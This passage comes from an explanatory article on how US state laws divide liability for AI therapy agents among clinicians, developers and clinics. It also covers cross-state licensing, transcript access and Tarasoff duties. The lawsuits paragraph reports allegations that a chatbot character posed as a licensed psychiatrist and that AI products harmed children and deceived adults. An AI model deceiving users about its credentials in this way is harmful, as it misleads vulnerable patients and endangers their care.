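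American law already has ways to divide responsibility like this. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and can be negligent themselves if they provide too few staff. Developers can face claims over a defective product or inadequate warnings. In the European Union, member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. An injured patient won't have to prove that the developer was negligent, but will still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

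The new state laws divide responsibility differently. In Illinois, a professional who uses AI for permitted support keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". The Rhode Island General Assembly exempted professionals from responsibility for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The consumer-protection section of Colorado's law imposes no liability on clinicians for failures attributable to the system's developer or the organisation that deploys it. A patient could still sue a Colorado clinician for malpractice, and a licensing board could still discipline the clinician for breaking the rules on AI.

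Rhode Island's approach is fairer to clinicians but may discourage them from looking closely. A therapist who approves a bad message has arguably made it their own clinical judgement, while one who never saw it can blame the vendor. The duty of reasonable oversight limits this problem only if regulators decide how much reading is reasonable. Vermont's House took the opposite approach, passing a version that defined "clinical responsibility" as a duty to review, approve and remain legally accountable for any use of AI. The final law left out this definition, but ordinary malpractice law still applies.

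The best-known lawsuits do not involve a supervising clinician. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* reports that Pennsylvania sued the same company in May 2026 over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults. These cases may make developers more careful, but they don't establish how a court would divide blame between a developer and a clinician who approved a message.

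A clinic can make it easier to divide responsibility fairly by keeping records of each approval. The system should store what the clinician saw, how long they had to decide, how many other conversations were waiting and whether the controls worked. An employer may be reluctant to collect evidence against itself, so regulators would probably have to require these records.

### State borders and transcripts

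American states generally regulate therapy according to where the patient is during the session. Patients can take an agent on their phone into another state, often without the clinician noticing. For example, a patient might use a mental health app lawfully at home in Salt Lake City, then open it in a Las Vegas hotel. Utah's law covers anyone located in the state when they use the chatbot, and Nevada's covers systems available to people in Nevada. An agent therefore needs to check the patient's approximate location, at least at the start of each conversation.

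The clinician who takes over also needs authority to practise where the patient is. PSYPACT, an agreement among most US states, lets approved psychologists treat patients remotely across state lines, but it doesn't cover other professions such as social workers. A national service therefore can't send each alert to whichever clinician is free, and splitting the staff by state and profession makes waits longer than they would be with a shared queue.

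Even PSYPACT may not qualify a psychologist from another state under Illinois's AI law, which requires a licence "issued by this State". They might still qualify under a broader phrase that covers other professionals the state has authorised. Colorado's law avoids most of this doubt by covering anyone lawfully permitted to provide psychotherapy there.

Clinicians also need access to what the agent wrote, but the law can make this difficult. In Utah, a supplier may not share users' messages with third parties, except for identifiable health information that a health care provider requests with the user's consent. A conversation about panic attacks clearly qualifies, but small talk about a football match might not, even if a therapist needs it to understand the exchange. A clinic should obtain consent for the whole transcript, but the wording of the exception leaves some doubt about whether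 that is enough.

In Rhode Island, if a patient tells a therapist that they have been using a chatbot on their own, the therapist becomes responsible for monitoring the patient's safety and intervening when necessary. The law gives the therapist no right to see the conversations, so the therapist has to ask the patient to share them or rely on the patient's account.

Access to patients' chatbot transcripts also brings duties. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger or should have recognised it by professional standards. Many states have since adopted narrower rules. If a patient tells a chatbot on Friday that they plan to hurt a former partner, and the therapist has access to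 the transcript but doesn't open it until Monday, a court would have to decide whether the therapist should have known on Friday. That may depend on what the clinic promised. A clinic that gives therapists access to every transcript should therefore set out which ones they must read and how soon, and give them paid time to do it.
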